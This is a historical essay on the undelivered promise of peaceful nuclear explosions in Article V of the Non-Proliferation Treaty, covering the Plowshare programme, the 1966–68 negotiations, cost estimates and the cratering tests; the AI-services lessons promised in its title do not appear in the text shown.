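# Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty: the undelivered promise of peaceful nuclear explosions, and its lessons for promising frontier AI services

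## What a peaceful nuclear explosion was, and what Article V promised

A peaceful nuclear explosion is a nuclear explosion set off for a civil purpose, such as digging a canal or freeing natural gas from dense rock. Article V of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) promised the benefits of such explosions to states that joined the treaty without nuclear weapons. States that already had nuclear explosives would carry out the explosions. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970, but no state has received an explosion under it.

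The NPT is an exchange between nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (text from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualify, and every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. The non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear explosives (Article II). They also promise to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear energy, inspect their nuclear materials to check that none are diverted to weapons (Article III). The nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear explosives or help anyone else build them (Article I). In return for their restraint, the non-nuclear-weapon states keep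 the right to civil nuclear energy and a claim to assistance with it (Article IV), gain access to the benefits of peaceful explosions (Article V), and receive a pledge from all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament (Article VI).

Article V needs more explanation today than Article IV, because nuclear power stations are still familiar, while the technology of peaceful nuclear explosions has all but vanished.

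### What engineers expected

In 1949, the year of the first Soviet nuclear test, the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Vyshinsky told the United Nations that his country was using atomic energy to irrigate deserts and cut through jungle. But the first Soviet civil explosion did not take place until 1965. A French writer, Camille Rougeron, argued for the civil use of thermonuclear explosives from 1951 and published a book on the subject in 1956, as Physics Today reported in 1961.

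The American programme grew out of the Suez crisis of autumn 1956. Gerald Johnson, who directed the work at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, described its origins in the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Proceedings of the Third Plowshare Symposium* (1964). After the crisis, a Livermore physicist, Harold Brown, wondered whether nuclear explosions could excavate a second sea-level canal, across Israel, in case the Suez Canal became unusable. In February 1957 Brown organised a secret meeting of the three American weapons laboratories. The participants discussed canals, harbours, water basins and the stripping of earth from ore, and they had fairly detailed cost estimates for a canal across Central America. They repeatedly said that the explosives would have to become much cleaner, or engineers would have to close off large areas for a long time while the radioactivity decayed.

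The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that then made the country's bombs and promoted its civil nuclear industry, set up a formal programme the same year. In September 1957 it fired Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton device (a kiloton is the energy of about 1,000 tonnes of TNT), inside a Nevada hillside. The test was encouraging because the explosion stayed underground. The AEC announced the programme on 6 June 1958 under the name Plowshare, which the Nevada National Security Site (2023) traces to the biblical injunction to beat swords into plowshares.

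Engineers sorted the possible uses by depth. A contained explosion is deep enough to stay sealed underground, where it opens a cavity and fractures the surrounding rock. Planners hoped to use contained explosions to release gas and oil, heat oil out of shale, break up copper ore so that liquids could leach out the metal underground, create storage caverns, and generate power from the heat left in salt beds. A cratering explosion is shallower and breaks the surface, throwing earth aside. The yield and depth determine the size of the crater, and a row of craters makes a channel. Cratering also releases radioactivity into the air, which became a legal problem in 1963, when the Test Ban Treaty outlawed any explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state where it takes place.

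The early hopes were mostly for cratering. Speakers at a public symposium in San Francisco in May 1959 presented 48 papers, including one on a 59-mile canal without locks, according to ENR's *Project Plowshare*. Project Chariot was to blast a harbour out of the Alaskan coast. Project Carryall was to use about 22 explosions to cut a 3.4 km pass through the Bristol Mountains in California for a highway and a railway, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*. The physicist Edward Teller, the programme's loudest advocate, wrote in 1962, "We will change the earth's surface to suit us." Pell (2023), in *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives?*, quotes this line and Teller's offer to Alaskans to move any mountain that stood in the wrong place.

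By mid-1964 Congress had voted about $45 million for Plowshare, and the programme was spending some $12 million a year. Its motives may not have been purely economic. Gilinsky (2024), in *More on nuclear treaties*, recalls a 1964 briefing at which Livermore's director confided that the real aim was to make the public comfortable with nuclear explosives, so that a president could more easily use them in war. This is one man's recollection of a private remark made sixty years earlier, and the early work on canals and costs suggests that many of the engineers took the civil uses seriously.

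### The price list of 1964

The projects looked attractive because nuclear explosives were compact and their energy was cheap. Engineers could lower a 25-kiloton device down a borehole less than a metre wide, while TNT with the same energy would have filled a spherical chamber about 30 metres across. In 1964 the AEC published projected charges of $350,000 for a 10-kiloton explosive and $600,000 for a 2-megaton one, which is 200 times as powerful. For yields in between, it told users to draw a straight line between the two points on semi-logarithmic paper, which means each tenfold increase in yield adds about $109,000.

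| Yield | Projected charge | Charge per kiloton |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilotons | $350,000 | $35,000 |
| 100 kilotons (interpolated) | about $459,000 | about $4,590 |
| 1 megaton (interpolated) | about $567,000 | about $567 |
| 2 megatons | $600,000 | $300 |

The curve was so flat because the nuclear materials cost little per kiloton. W. J. Frank, a Livermore physicist who presented the charges at the 1964 symposium, put fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that every device needed, at about $600 for each kiloton it could release. Thermonuclear fuel cost about $100. Most of the price of a small device therefore went on precision manufacture, inspection of every part and security, and a larger device needed little more of any of these. Fusion also produced less radioactivity than fission. Bigger explosions were thus cheaper per unit of energy and, in principle, cleaner, which favoured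 very large projects. Frank mentioned a canal across Central America that would need 300 devices.

The list covered the nuclear materials, fabrication, assembly, arming and firing, but not the safety studies, the drilling, the transport of the device or its placement in the hole. The AEC released the figures for feasibility studies only and based them on a future in which it would be producing explosives in quantity for routine commercial use. At the time it had no authority to sell them commercially, and it said that routine use would need more research first.

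### One device, two uses

A nuclear device that can dig a harbour can also destroy a city. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. Pell describes the first design for the Chariot harbour as calling for five thermonuclear devices with a yield of 2.4 megatons, about 160 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Even the smallest charges in the Carryall plan, at 20 kilotons, were more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb.

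Refinements for civil work did little to distinguish the devices from weapons. Frank said designers could prioritize low cost, a narrow casing or low radioactivity, depending on the job, but that military users often wanted a narrow casing too. He said a megaton device for deep mining could fit into a cylinder two feet across. Getting a smaller share of the energy from fission reduces fallout without weakening the blast. The difference between a civil device and a weapon is the owner's intended use, which can change.

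The NPT therefore makes no exception for civil devices. Articles I and II apply to "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", and the inspections under Article III are meant to catch diversion to either. A state that joined the treaty without nuclear weapons also gave up making nuclear explosives for civil engineering, at a time when the United States was advertising them as the future of canal building. According to Gilinsky, non-nuclear-weapon states feared exclusion from an important technology and insisted on a guarantee of access. Brazil and India defended a right to make peaceful nuclear explosives themselves.

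Providing nuclear explosions without handing over the explosives reconciled the ban with the guarantee. The AEC had already adopted this approach for American customers in 1958. The customer would supply the site and a lined hole, and the AEC would supply the explosive as part of a service. Article V offered foreign governments a similar service.

### Article V, clause by clause

The first of the article's four sentences places a duty on "Each Party to the Treaty", so it applies to Mexico as much as to the United States, although only a nuclear-weapon state could lawfully fire the device. Each party must take "appropriate measures to ensure" that the benefits become available. In 1970 the AEC told Congress that the article did not define an appropriate measure, require the development of any particular application, or set a level of effort or a timescale.

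Article V promises "potential benefits from any peaceful applications of nuclear explosions". The word "potential" protected the suppliers if the technology came to nothing, since they would then have no benefits to share. The promise covered "any" peaceful application, which favoured the recipients if several uses proved practical. The phrase was so loose that sceptics suggested it might cover only new findings about earthquakes or soil. American officials read it as a promise of explosion services once an application had been developed and could be provided commercially, and thought it obliged nobody to conduct experiments abroad.

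Suppliers must treat the non-nuclear-weapon states that have joined the treaty, who are the beneficiaries, "on a non-discriminatory basis". During the negotiations, the United States also promised that foreign customers would pay no more than domestic ones and that it would not use access for political bargaining. The article contains no procedure for a state that believes a supplier has passed it over.

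The wording on price is more exact. The charge for the devices must be "as low as possible" and must exclude research and development. This exclusion mattered because a state starting from nothing would have had to pay for all of that research and development before its first useful shot. It cost the suppliers little. The State Department reasoned that the United States had spent by far the largest part of that money on weapons and would have spent the rest with or without a treaty. The concession covered the original design of the device, but a customer would still pay for planning and engineering its own project. It also applied only to "the explosive devices used". A 1965 estimate for a canal across Panama put explosives and firing at roughly 15 per cent of the total cost, so even if the devices had been free, the recipient would have paid most of the bill.

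Article V sets two further conditions on how the service is provided. It must be "in accordance with this Treaty", so the ban on transfers in Article I still applies, and it must take place under "appropriate international observation" and through "appropriate international procedures". Observation meant having outsiders present to confirm that the supplier kept control of the device throughout and that the explosion served its declared purpose. Article V uses the word "appropriate" four times, but the treaty does not define it.

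Together these conditions determined what a recipient would get. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, described the planned service to the Senate during its hearings on the treaty. After a technical review that covered health and safety, the United States would build the device, carry it from the assembly plant to the site, place it, arm it and fire it. The recipient would make the local preparations, pay, and own the resulting harbour, cavern or better gas well. It would never hold the device, see the design or learn how to make another, so it would have to go back to the supplier for every explosion. Article IV, by contrast, provides for exchanges of equipment, materials and technical information, and a country that buys a reactor can run it and train its own engineers on it.

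Article V gave a state two ways to obtain the benefits. It could go through "an appropriate international body with adequate representation of non-nuclear-weapon States", under one or more special international agreements, or it could make a bilateral agreement with a supplier. The international route gave recipients a say in how the service ran, but the treaty did not name the body, and nobody had yet written the agreement it needed. A bilateral deal could start sooner, but the recipient would have to bargain alone with a much stronger partner.

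Article V required negotiations on the explosion service to begin "as soon as possible after the Treaty enters into force", but set no date for starting or finishing them. The treaty was stricter about what the non-nuclear-weapon states had to do in exchange. Article III required the original members among them to start negotiating their inspection agreements with the IAEA within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and to have those agreements in operation within eighteen months of the start of talks.

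## How the promise entered the treaty, 1966 to 1968

The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament negotiated most of the NPT in Geneva. The United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the committee and wrote the main drafts. The other members included their allies and eight states outside both alliances, among them Brazil, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. Shaker (1980), who attended the talks as a member of the Egyptian delegation, gives a detailed account of them in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. The treaty drafts of 1965 and early 1966 contained nothing about peaceful explosions. The promise grew out of a ban on them, and delegates strengthened the promise in steps over the next two years.

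### The American offer

On 9 August 1966 the American delegate, Adrian Fisher, told the committee that any state that learned to set off nuclear explosions for civil purposes would also learn to set off weapons, so the treaty had to forbid both to states without nuclear weapons. He said these states could still benefit from civil explosions. Once such explosions became technically and economically feasible, a nuclear-weapon state could carry them out for others while keeping control of the device. Only Britain and Canada commented on the idea before the committee adjourned for the year, and both liked it.

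In February 1967 President Lyndon Johnson told the committee that the United States would join other nuclear-weapon states in a commitment to make civil explosions available without discrimination. A month later, on 21 March, the American delegation set out five principles:

- If and when a civil use that the 1963 Test Ban Treaty permitted proved feasible, nuclear-weapon states should offer an explosion service, and the state performing the explosion would control it.
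- States that preferred to do so could apply through an international body in which non-nuclear-weapon states took part. The body might consider whether a project was feasible, which requests should come first, and what safety precautions were necessary.
- Charges should be as low as possible and should leave out research and development.
- The parties to the Test Ban Treaty would consult one another about any amendment that a feasible project required.
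- Nuclear-weapon states would work out the conditions and procedures in full consultation with the others.

The American offer already contained much of Article V, including the control of the device, the international body and the rule on price. All of this depended on the technology working. The United States offered a service "if and when" it did, but did not undertake to make it work.

Both superpowers wanted to put these arrangements in a separate agreement. That would have let them finish the NPT without first settling how an explosion service would run, but the non-nuclear-weapon states would have had to renounce nuclear explosives of their own before they knew the terms of that service.

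The United States was also the only declared supplier. Soviet delegates defended the scheme's merits throughout the negotiations, but Shaker notes that the Soviet Union first publicly described itself as a future supplier in April 1969, after the treaty had opened for signature. Britain had no substantial programme, and France and China took no part in the negotiations.

### Brazil and India refuse

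Most governments accepted that exempting civil nuclear explosives from the treaty would leave a loophole, but Brazil and India did not. In October 1966 an Indian delegate objected at the United Nations to what he called "non-proliferation in science and technology". In May 1967 Brazil told the Geneva committee that it had no intention of acquiring nuclear weapons but would not give up the right to research, make or receive nuclear explosives for large engineering projects.

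The Brazilian delegation supported this position by arguing that research on nuclear energy would at some stage involve explosions, so a ban on them would hold back all civil nuclear development. It said the ban would not reliably stop weapons either, because a state could build one without exploding anything first. It added that a state that had mastered civil explosions would still need several further steps before it had a weapon. Brazil compared the demand to asking peaceful countries to stop making dynamite for industry. The uses it had in mind included digging canals, joining river basins, and recovering oil and gas.

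Brazil was right that a ban on explosions could not by itself prevent a state from making a bomb, but this is a reason to add other controls and does not make the explosive harmless. Turning a civil device into a military one did take further steps, since a military force needs a way to deliver its bombs, but that does not refute Fisher's point that the explosive itself would already work as a weapon. The comparison with dynamite fails because the world had not tried to keep dynamite out of national armouries. Brazil's complaint about dependence was harder to dismiss. Brazil and India both warned that the technological gap would widen if all other countries had to rely on the nuclear-weapon states, and nothing in the American offer would have narrowed it.

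In June 1967, India's delegate said that Switzerland did not manufacture cars but would hardly sign away the right to do so. India likewise would much rather import civil nuclear explosives than build them, but it wanted this to be its own economic decision and would not accept a prohibition.

India had another reason, which its delegates did not press in the debate about canals and cars. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, facing China on one side and Pakistan on the other, saw no alternative to keeping the option of producing nuclear weapons, according to *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, the National Security Archive's collection of declassified American documents. A right to make civil explosives would have preserved that option, whatever India's engineers intended. The same collection records Brazilian complaints that the treaty was an affront to national sovereignty. It is therefore hard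 to tell from the speeches alone whether the economic case was sincere.

Brazil also based a legal argument on the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American states had opened for signature in February 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of their region. Article 18 of that treaty lets members carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, even with devices similar to those in nuclear weapons, provided that they respect the rest of the treaty. When Brazil signed in May 1967, it declared that the article allowed members to carry out such explosions by their own means. Argentina and Nicaragua made similar arguments.

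Mexico read the article the other way. Alfonso García Robles, the Mexican diplomat whom many regarded as the treaty's architect, pointed to its Article 5, which defines a nuclear weapon by its objective characteristics. A state that wanted to carry out a peaceful explosion would first have to prove that it could do so without a device that fit this definition. Experts agreed that nobody could yet build such an explosive, so in practice the treaty barred members from making nuclear explosives even for peaceful use. The drafting history partly supports him. A 1966 draft defined a weapon by the military purpose its owner intended and allowed members to develop civil explosives under certain arrangements. The negotiators later dropped the definition based on intention.

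In October 1967 Brazil proposed formal amendments to the NPT that would have preserved the right to make civil nuclear explosives. The United States and the Soviet Union rejected them because they would have reopened the loophole. India was the only other committee member to sympathise.

Some industrial states also worried about falling behind. Goldschmidt, who later chaired the IAEA's Board of Governors, recalled that most of them feared a handicap in civil nuclear competition and were anxious to gain from peaceful explosions. But Japan and Italy did not insist on building their own civil devices, and accepted the ban on the understanding that it should lapse for these devices if scientists ever found a way to distinguish them from weapons.

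### Mexico's article

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty, which for the first time extended the ban to "other nuclear explosive devices". The benefits of civil explosions, the compensation for this binding ban, appeared only in a paragraph of the preamble, which states intentions and creates no separate duty. Only a minority of the committee found this satisfactory. Switzerland, which was not on the committee, later joined the calls to move the promise into an article.

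Mexico wrote the article, and Jorge Castañeda, its ambassador to the committee, presented it on 19 September along with proposals on civil nuclear energy, disarmament and nuclear-free zones. Castañeda considered the draft treaty largely satisfactory but did not think it balanced the obligations of nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states. His text reused much of the American language of March and tightened it in three places. It put the duty to assist on the nuclear-weapon states. Requests for help would go through international bodies in which non-nuclear-weapon states had adequate representation, under procedures set by a special agreement. According to the American telegram that reported the proposal, now in the National Security Archive, suppliers could not withhold assistance "because of extraneous considerations", which would have ruled out refusals on political grounds.

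Castañeda deliberately left out bilateral deals. He explained that non-nuclear-weapon states were rightly reluctant to depend on the nuclear powers' good will for the service.

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted an article on peaceful nuclear explosions mainly to win support from states without nuclear weapons, whose votes they needed at the UN. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) published the American records of the two governments' talks. In April 1967 Henry Owen, the State Department's head of policy planning, had warned that states without nuclear weapons had a "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". The American delegation in Geneva saw Mexico's amendments as a chance to show that the treaty took account of reasonable requests. When Fisher discussed the amendments with his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Roshchin,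 on 2 October, neither showed enthusiasm for the article on explosions, but Roshchin thought they should include it "in view of Mexican desire [to] help us".

The Soviet and American delegations then bargained over how much of it to keep. On 10 October the Soviets argued for keeping the phrase "appropriate international body", because responsible non-aligned states had asked for one. The Americans wanted looser language. Three days later the Soviets were considering "appropriate international procedures" instead, and by 18 November the two delegations had agreed on a text. The non-aligned members met to discuss Mexico's proposals and reacted very favourably as a group, although India and Brazil complained that the proposals did not go far enough.

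Britain objected to the duty itself. On 10 October its delegate told the committee that Britain could not accept Mexico's wording, because it could be read as obliging every nuclear-weapon state to develop the technology for other countries, even if it had neither the wish nor the resources to do so. Britain had no extensive programme and could not offer the service to others. Given its geography and population density, it was not sure the technique would ever be useful at home.

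Britain's objection was fair in its own case, because a state could qualify as a nuclear-weapon state without knowing how to excavate with nuclear explosives. The drafters could have met the objection by limiting the duty to states with a working technology, but they placed it on every party to the treaty.

### "Co-operate"

The drafts of 18 January 1968 were the first to contain an Article V. Under it, each party undertook "to co-operate" to ensure that the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions reached non-nuclear-weapon states. Britain was content and said it would contribute if it ever developed the technology. The text kept Mexico's international body but added bilateral agreements as a second route, which let a supplier choose its customers. It dropped the clause against extraneous considerations, although American delegates gave an oral assurance against political bargaining.

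Early commentators on the draft observed that the word "co-operate" did not necessarily oblige a nuclear-weapon state to supply an explosion on request, even for a sound project. India made the same criticism at the UN in May, seeing "no binding commitment" in an undertaking merely to co-operate.

On 13 February 1968 Sweden proposed that every civil nuclear explosion should require a licence from an international organ, including explosions that a nuclear-weapon state carried out on its own territory. It also asked the committee to delete the bilateral route and to extend the benefits to all states. Sweden was concerned that if a future comprehensive test ban left the nuclear-weapon states free to conduct civil explosions at their own discretion, any of them could disguise a weapon test as a civil explosion. Under the Swedish proposal, the international organ would have decided whether an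 explosion was civil, whether the United States and the Soviet Union conducted it for themselves or for another state.

The Swedish delegation disliked bilateral deals for a related reason. The draft did not yet require international observation, so two governments could use a civil project as cover for military co-operation. Egypt and Canada shared this concern. Some early commentators on the treaty also feared that such deals might hinder the creation of an international system. Australia, however, strongly favoured the bilateral route, and American officials later defended it as quicker than the international one.

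The two chairmen turned Sweden down. The American delegate argued on 22 February that the text could accommodate a licence later, because any international approval that a future test ban required for civil explosions would count as one of the "appropriate international procedures". Sweden replied that a proper fix might require amending the NPT, which would be cumbersome and which any nuclear-weapon state could veto. Shaker, who admired the proposal's aim, acknowledged that it would have placed unprecedented limits on what those states could do in civil nuclear energy. The nuclear-weapon states were asking other countries to accept such limits, but had the power to refuse them for themselves.

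### Supply or build

During discussions of Article V, the American, Canadian and Soviet delegations repeatedly told the others that building civil explosives would be ruinously expensive. Canada made the case at length on 21 February 1968. It took cost estimates for a weapons programme from a UN report on nuclear weapons and argued that they applied equally to a civil programme because the work was the same.

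A volume edited by the physicist Frank Barnaby, which Shaker cites, estimated that a superpower might supply explosives for as little as $350,000 per megaton. A state that bore all the research and development costs itself would pay about $50 million per megaton, or about 143 times as much. Shaker does not report that any delegate used these figures in the negotiations.

The supplied price is on the low side. The American price list of 1964 implies about $567,000 for a single one-megaton device, which would reduce the ratio to about 88. A larger uncertainty concerns the $50 million. Research and development is mostly a fixed cost, so its share of each megaton depends on how many megatons the state goes on to use. Suppose that the first megaton costs $50 million with all the development included, and that every further megaton costs a home producer the same $350,000 that a superpower would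 charge:

| Megatons used in total | Average cost per megaton, home-built | Ratio to supplied price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million | 143 |
| 10 | about $5.3 million | 15 |
| 100 | about $850,000 | 2.4 |

This calculation understates a home producer's likely costs, since a newcomer would be unlikely to manufacture explosives as cheaply as the United States. Even so, it shows that the argument should have persuaded a country that wanted one harbour, which would have been foolish to develop its own explosive, more than one that hoped to join river basins and cut canals for decades, which could expect the gap to shrink. Brazil described its ambitions in the latter terms.

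The argument also did not address the reasons that Brazil and India had given. India had already said that it would prefer to import explosions, but it objected to losing the choice to develop its own, and a low price did not change that. For a government that also wanted to keep a weapons option, the $50 million would have bought knowledge that a supplied explosion would not provide.

States that were willing to sign worried about the price of the explosions they would be supplied. Ethiopia asked in February how far it would differ from what a monopolist would charge. Sweden noticed that an American gas company had joined French and Belgian explosives manufacturers in a firm called Nobelpaso Geonuclear, which planned to advise on civil explosions and provide services for them. The Swedish delegate found this hard to reconcile with the promise of very low charges as a kind of technical assistance,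 since the company evidently hoped to make a profit. The United States answered that monopoly pricing would not apply. The Soviet delegate went further at the UN in May and claimed that Article V would make it impossible for a nuclear power to profit from civil explosions in non-nuclear countries. The article contains no formula for the price, and nobody is assigned to check it.

### The change at the United Nations

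The superpowers sent a joint draft to the UN General Assembly in March 1968 with Article V unchanged. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, debated the treaty from late April. Mexico again took the lead. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum for Presidential Approval* (1968), the Mexican president had instructed his delegation on 19 April to seek changes that would widen support for the treaty, to mediate between the Latin American governments, and to protect the Treaty of Tlatelolco.

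On 16 May Mexico proposed that each party undertake to adopt the "pertinent measures to ensure" that the benefits became available. Mexico worked out the details with the two superpowers, and Colombia and Chile took part. On 31 May the United States and the Soviet Union presented a revised treaty in which "take appropriate measures to ensure" replaced "co-operate". Mexico also secured a requirement for international observation and the words "in accordance with this Treaty", which keep the ban on transfers in force.

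Mexico was less successful on timing. It had wanted the Assembly to urgently approve the special agreement on the international service, but the final text calls only for an early start to negotiations.

| Date | Form of the promise | Who owed it | What they owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March 1967 | American principles | Nuclear-weapon states | A service, if and when feasible |
| 24 August 1967 | Preamble | No particular state | An intention |
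| 19 September 1967 | Mexico's proposed article | Nuclear-weapon states | Assistance through international bodies |
| 18 January 1968 | Article V, first text | Each party | To "co-operate" to ensure the benefits |
| 31 May 1968 | Article V, final text | Each party | To "take appropriate measures to ensure" them |

In September, Mexico had proposed a specific obligation on nuclear-weapon states. The verb became stronger between January and May, but the duty stayed with "each party".

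The revision helped to win votes, but it did not win over the states that objected to the ban. The *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* (1968), written on 14 June, recounts that Argentina and Brazil recognised the treaty's value but would not support it while it prohibited them from carrying out peaceful explosions.

South Africa feared political discrimination in particular. In February the superpowers had assured the Geneva committee that devices would not be scarce once the technique was feasible, and that the choice between an international and a bilateral route would protect customers against discrimination. Neither assurance would help a state that every supplier wished to avoid. In May the South African delegate said that other international bodies had tried to deprive certain members of their rights on political grounds.

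### What the final words required

When the revised text appeared, the American representative told the First Committee that the new language bound the parties explicitly and emphatically. American officials gave Congress a much more restrained account in 1969 and 1970. In testimony that Shaker quotes, they said Article V covered only developed applications sold commercially and created no duty to experiment abroad or to meet a set timetable or level of effort. Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, wrote to the Senate in 1969 that the negotiating record supported the limit to commercial services.

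The officials had a motive to read the article narrowly, because Congress would have to pay for whatever it required. Their reading nevertheless agrees with most of the record. The American principles of March 1967 had promised a service only if and when a use proved feasible. Britain had refused in open session to develop the technology for others, and the superpowers had rewritten the duty to accommodate Britain. A delegate who followed the debates could not reasonably have believed that the final text committed anyone to a research programme or a deadline. Shaker, whose country hoped to receive the service, thought it inconceivable that the drafters could have specified applications while the technology was still experimental.

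The word "commercial" is harder to reconcile with what recipients said they had been promised. Delegates from Nigeria, Mexico, Egypt and Ethiopia described the benefits as compensation for giving up explosives of their own, and Sweden had spoken of technical assistance. During 1968 Malta and Mexico looked for ways to reduce what recipients would pay, such as having suppliers cover the transport of the device and setting up a voluntary fund for states that could not afford a project. Seaborg told the Senate that the foreign customer would bear the full cost of materials, manufacture and firing. The treaty's wording supports his reading, since it refers to a low charge and not to aid. But a government that had given up a technology in exchange for access to it could fairly have expected more than the right to buy that access.

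Even on the American reading, "ensure" meant that once a nuclear-weapon state had a civil application in commercial use, it could hardly offer the service to its own citizens and refuse it to every foreign party. The United States accepted this and began preparing legislation, because the AEC's existing powers covered only research and demonstration projects.

No application could become commercial without many more experiments, and Article V did not require suppliers to conduct any, at home or abroad. A supplier could therefore postpone its obligation indefinitely by leaving the technology unfinished. The recipients could not speed up the work, because they could not legally experiment with nuclear explosives of their own.

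Suppliers could still experiment abroad for their own reasons. In February 1969 Senator J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, asked Seaborg whether it was "a little odd" to plan a nuclear harbour in north-western Australia, which had not signed the treaty, when other countries had. Seaborg replied that the harbour was a research project, outside the service described in Article V. It suited the AEC's own programme and replaced an experiment the agency would otherwise have done elsewhere. His answer was consistent with the official reading, but it meant that joining the treaty gave a state no priority for the only kind of explosion then available.

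Some members of Congress took the obligation more seriously than the AEC's wording required. Craig Hosmer, who sat on the joint committee that oversaw the agency, worried in 1969 that Plowshare was moving too slowly for the United States to keep its promise under Article V. Officials answered such complaints by giving assurances that they were doing more work on the international arrangements.

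## What the explosions achieved and why the programmes shrank, 1961 to 1988

Article V promised only "potential benefits", so its value depended on whether nuclear explosions could do civil work better or more cheaply than ordinary methods. The United States and the Soviet Union both tried to find out. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 1998) counts twelve American field experiments between 1961 and 1973 and 122 Soviet explosions between 1965 and 1988. Milo Nordyke had headed a centre for arms-control studies at Livermore, and much of his Soviet evidence came from Russia's atomic energy ministry, so neither he nor his main source was neutral. His history nevertheless records many failures. The World Nuclear Association gives totals of 27 American and 124 Soviet tests, with the American figure higher probably because it includes tests of new explosive designs,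 which Nordyke lists separately.

Five American tests did most to settle what the technology could offer:

| Test | Date | Yield | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sedan | 6 July 1962 | 104 kilotons | Cratering in dry soil | Crater 390 m wide; heaviest fallout of the programme |
| Gasbuggy | 10 December 1967 | 29 kilotons | Freeing natural gas | More gas, but radioactive and unsold |
| Schooner | 8 December 1968 | 30 kilotons | Cratering in wet rock | Crater; debris reached Canada |
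| Rulison | 10 September 1969 | 40 to 43 kilotons (sources differ) | Freeing natural gas | Similar to Gasbuggy |
| Rio Blanco | 17 May 1973 | Three devices of 33 kilotons | Freeing gas from a thick formation | Much less tritium, still unsold |

### Craters and the 1963 treaty

Plowshare's first field experiment, Gnome, was an explosion of about three kilotons in a New Mexico salt bed in December 1961, designed to be contained underground. The United States had invited observers from every UN member. Shortly after the explosion, a cloud of radioactive gas escaped through a leak in the access tunnel's seal.

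Sedan, seven months later, showed that a single nuclear device could move a great deal of earth. Engineers buried it 194 metres down in the Nevada desert. The ground rose in a dome 90 metres high and burst, throwing out more than 10 million tonnes of material and leaving a crater 100 metres deep. Radioactive dust fell as far away as Iowa and South Dakota, more than 1,000 km downwind.

Sedan dug its crater in loose, dry soil, but a canal would have to cross hard and wet rock and would need a continuous row of craters. The later experiments therefore changed one condition at a time. In March 1968, Buggy set off a row of five 1.1-kiloton charges in basalt, about 46 metres apart. Schooner tested a larger explosion in wet rock that December. The weapons laboratories also fired nine shots between 1963 and 1970 to develop a cleaner excavation explosive. According to Nordyke, each device in the final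 design would release no more fission products into the air than a 20-ton fission explosion.

Buggy and Schooner also had to comply with the 1963 Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited explosions that sent debris across borders. The American draft had exempted civil explosions if all parties approved them, but the negotiators dropped the exemption after the Soviet Union objected. The treaty set no minimum amount of debris, so read literally it banned any explosion that sent even a trace across a border. The AEC adopted a looser reading, under which a cratering shot was lawful unless there was enough debris abroad to show that it came from a recent test in the United States.

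Nordyke maintains that every American cratering shot after 1963 stayed within this reading, but that is hard to reconcile with the detection of Schooner's debris in Canada. Schooner was well under a third of Sedan's size, and a canal would have needed hundreds of explosions, many of them much larger.

The Soviet Union had the same trouble. Its first civil explosion, Chagan, sent radioactivity over Japan in January 1965. The United States took the explosion for a leaking weapon test and demanded an explanation. Soviet officials replied that too little radioactivity had escaped for any to have fallen outside the country, and after further exchanges the two governments let the matter drop. In February 1971 another Soviet cratering shot, Taiga, used devices designed to produce much less fission debris. The United States, Sweden and other countries still detected it, and some protested.

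Cleaner devices reduced the fallout but did not make the method lawful. A canal dug with 300 of the new American explosives, each releasing just under the 20-ton equivalent, would still put the fission products of almost six kilotons into the air. At the Senate hearings on the 1963 treaty, Seaborg had said that the United States could not dig a canal across a small Central American country without renegotiating the treaty. American and Soviet scientists held four rounds of talks between 1969 and 1975 but reached no agreement. The Soviet side sought a shared interpretation of the treaty or an amendment that would replace detection with a health-based limit on radiation.

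### The canal study

Cratering seemed most valuable for digging a sea-level canal across Central America. The Panama Canal's locks limited the size of ships, and planners worried that an enemy could easily disable the canal. Congress ordered a study in 1964, and the Atlantic-Pacific Interoceanic Canal Study Commission began work in April 1965.

Early estimates suggested that nuclear excavation could make a sea-level canal much cheaper. According to *Sea Level Canal Studies 1964-1970*, Congress heard in 1964 that a canal could cost from $620 million, with nuclear excavation at San Blas in Panama, to $13 billion, with conventional digging at Tehuantepec in Mexico. That range exaggerates the advantage of nuclear digging because the two figures are also for different routes. *Nuclear Excavation of a Sea-Level Isthmian Canal* (1964), an engineering paper, compared methods along nine routes and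 found that nuclear explosives could reduce the cost of excavation by up to 90 per cent and the total cost by about 65 per cent. These two figures are consistent if excavation made up about 72 per cent of the cost of a conventional canal and nuclear explosives did not reduce the other costs.

These savings assumed that the craters would need little further work. Explosives and firing made up only about 15 per cent of a nuclear canal's total cost, so the project's economics depended mainly on other costs. These included evacuating about 30,000 people from the area, which nuclear excavation would have required.

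Hughes (1969), an American lieutenant colonel who analysed the designs, considered nuclear methods for Route 17, across the Darién region of Panama, and for a route along the Atrato and Truandó rivers in north-western Colombia. An army engineer recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the method would save money only if a row of explosions left a clean ditch, deep enough for ships. If crews had to return with excavators to clear rubble or collapsed slopes, much of the saving would disappear. He said the scientists knew nothing about this problem until the engineers raised it. The commission eventually consulted leading specialists in soil mechanics.

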